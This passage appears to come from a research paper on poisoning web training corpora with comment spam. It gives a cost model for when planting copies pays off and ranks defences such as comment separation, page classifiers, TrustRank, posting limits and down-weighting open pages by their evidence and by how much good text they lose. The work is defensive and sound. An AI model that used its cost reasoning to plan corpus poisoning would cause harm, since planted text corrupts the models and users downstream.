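An attack is profitable when its expected reward, qV, exceeds kc/p, the cost of getting enough copies into the corpus. The table ranks the four terms by how much a defence acting on each could do against comment spam without losing much good text.

| Term | Defence | Evidence | Good text lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inclusion (p) | Separate treatment of comments | Untested against planted text | Useful comments, and forum answers if the rule is too broad |
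| | Comparing copies over time | Untested in a corpus | New comments, or whole new pages |
| | Link attributes as features | Combining weak features worked against search spam | Little as one feature, much as a strict rule |
| | Page classifiers | Caught 86.2% of search spam | 1.3% of good pages |
| | TrustRank | Removed nearly all spam from the top of a ranking | 45% of good sites in the sample at one cut-off |
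| 2. Cost (c) | Accounts and posting limits | Untested by Graf and colleagues | No articles, but some honest comments |
| 3. Dose (k) | Lower weight for open pages | Untested | About 0.8% of pages count for less |
| 4. Reward (V) | Honouring opt-outs | Publishers' own accounts | More than 28% of C4's critical sources |

Choosing what to include in the corpus ranks first because a corpus maker can change it without anyone else's help, and separating out comments could remove every copy from a campaign at once. Page classifiers and TrustRank have the best test results but rank below comment separation because they score the page or site that hosts the comment. They would rank above it for spam on the spammer's own website.

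Raising the cost of posting ranks second because it depends on site owners and because a spammer can reuse an account until someone blocks it. Lower weight ranks third because it affects only some of the places where people can post, and adversaries with enough money can offset it by planting more text.

Reward comes last because corpus makers have little control over it. They cannot block a spammer's card payments, and honouring opt-outs changes some publishers' motives but not spammers'.
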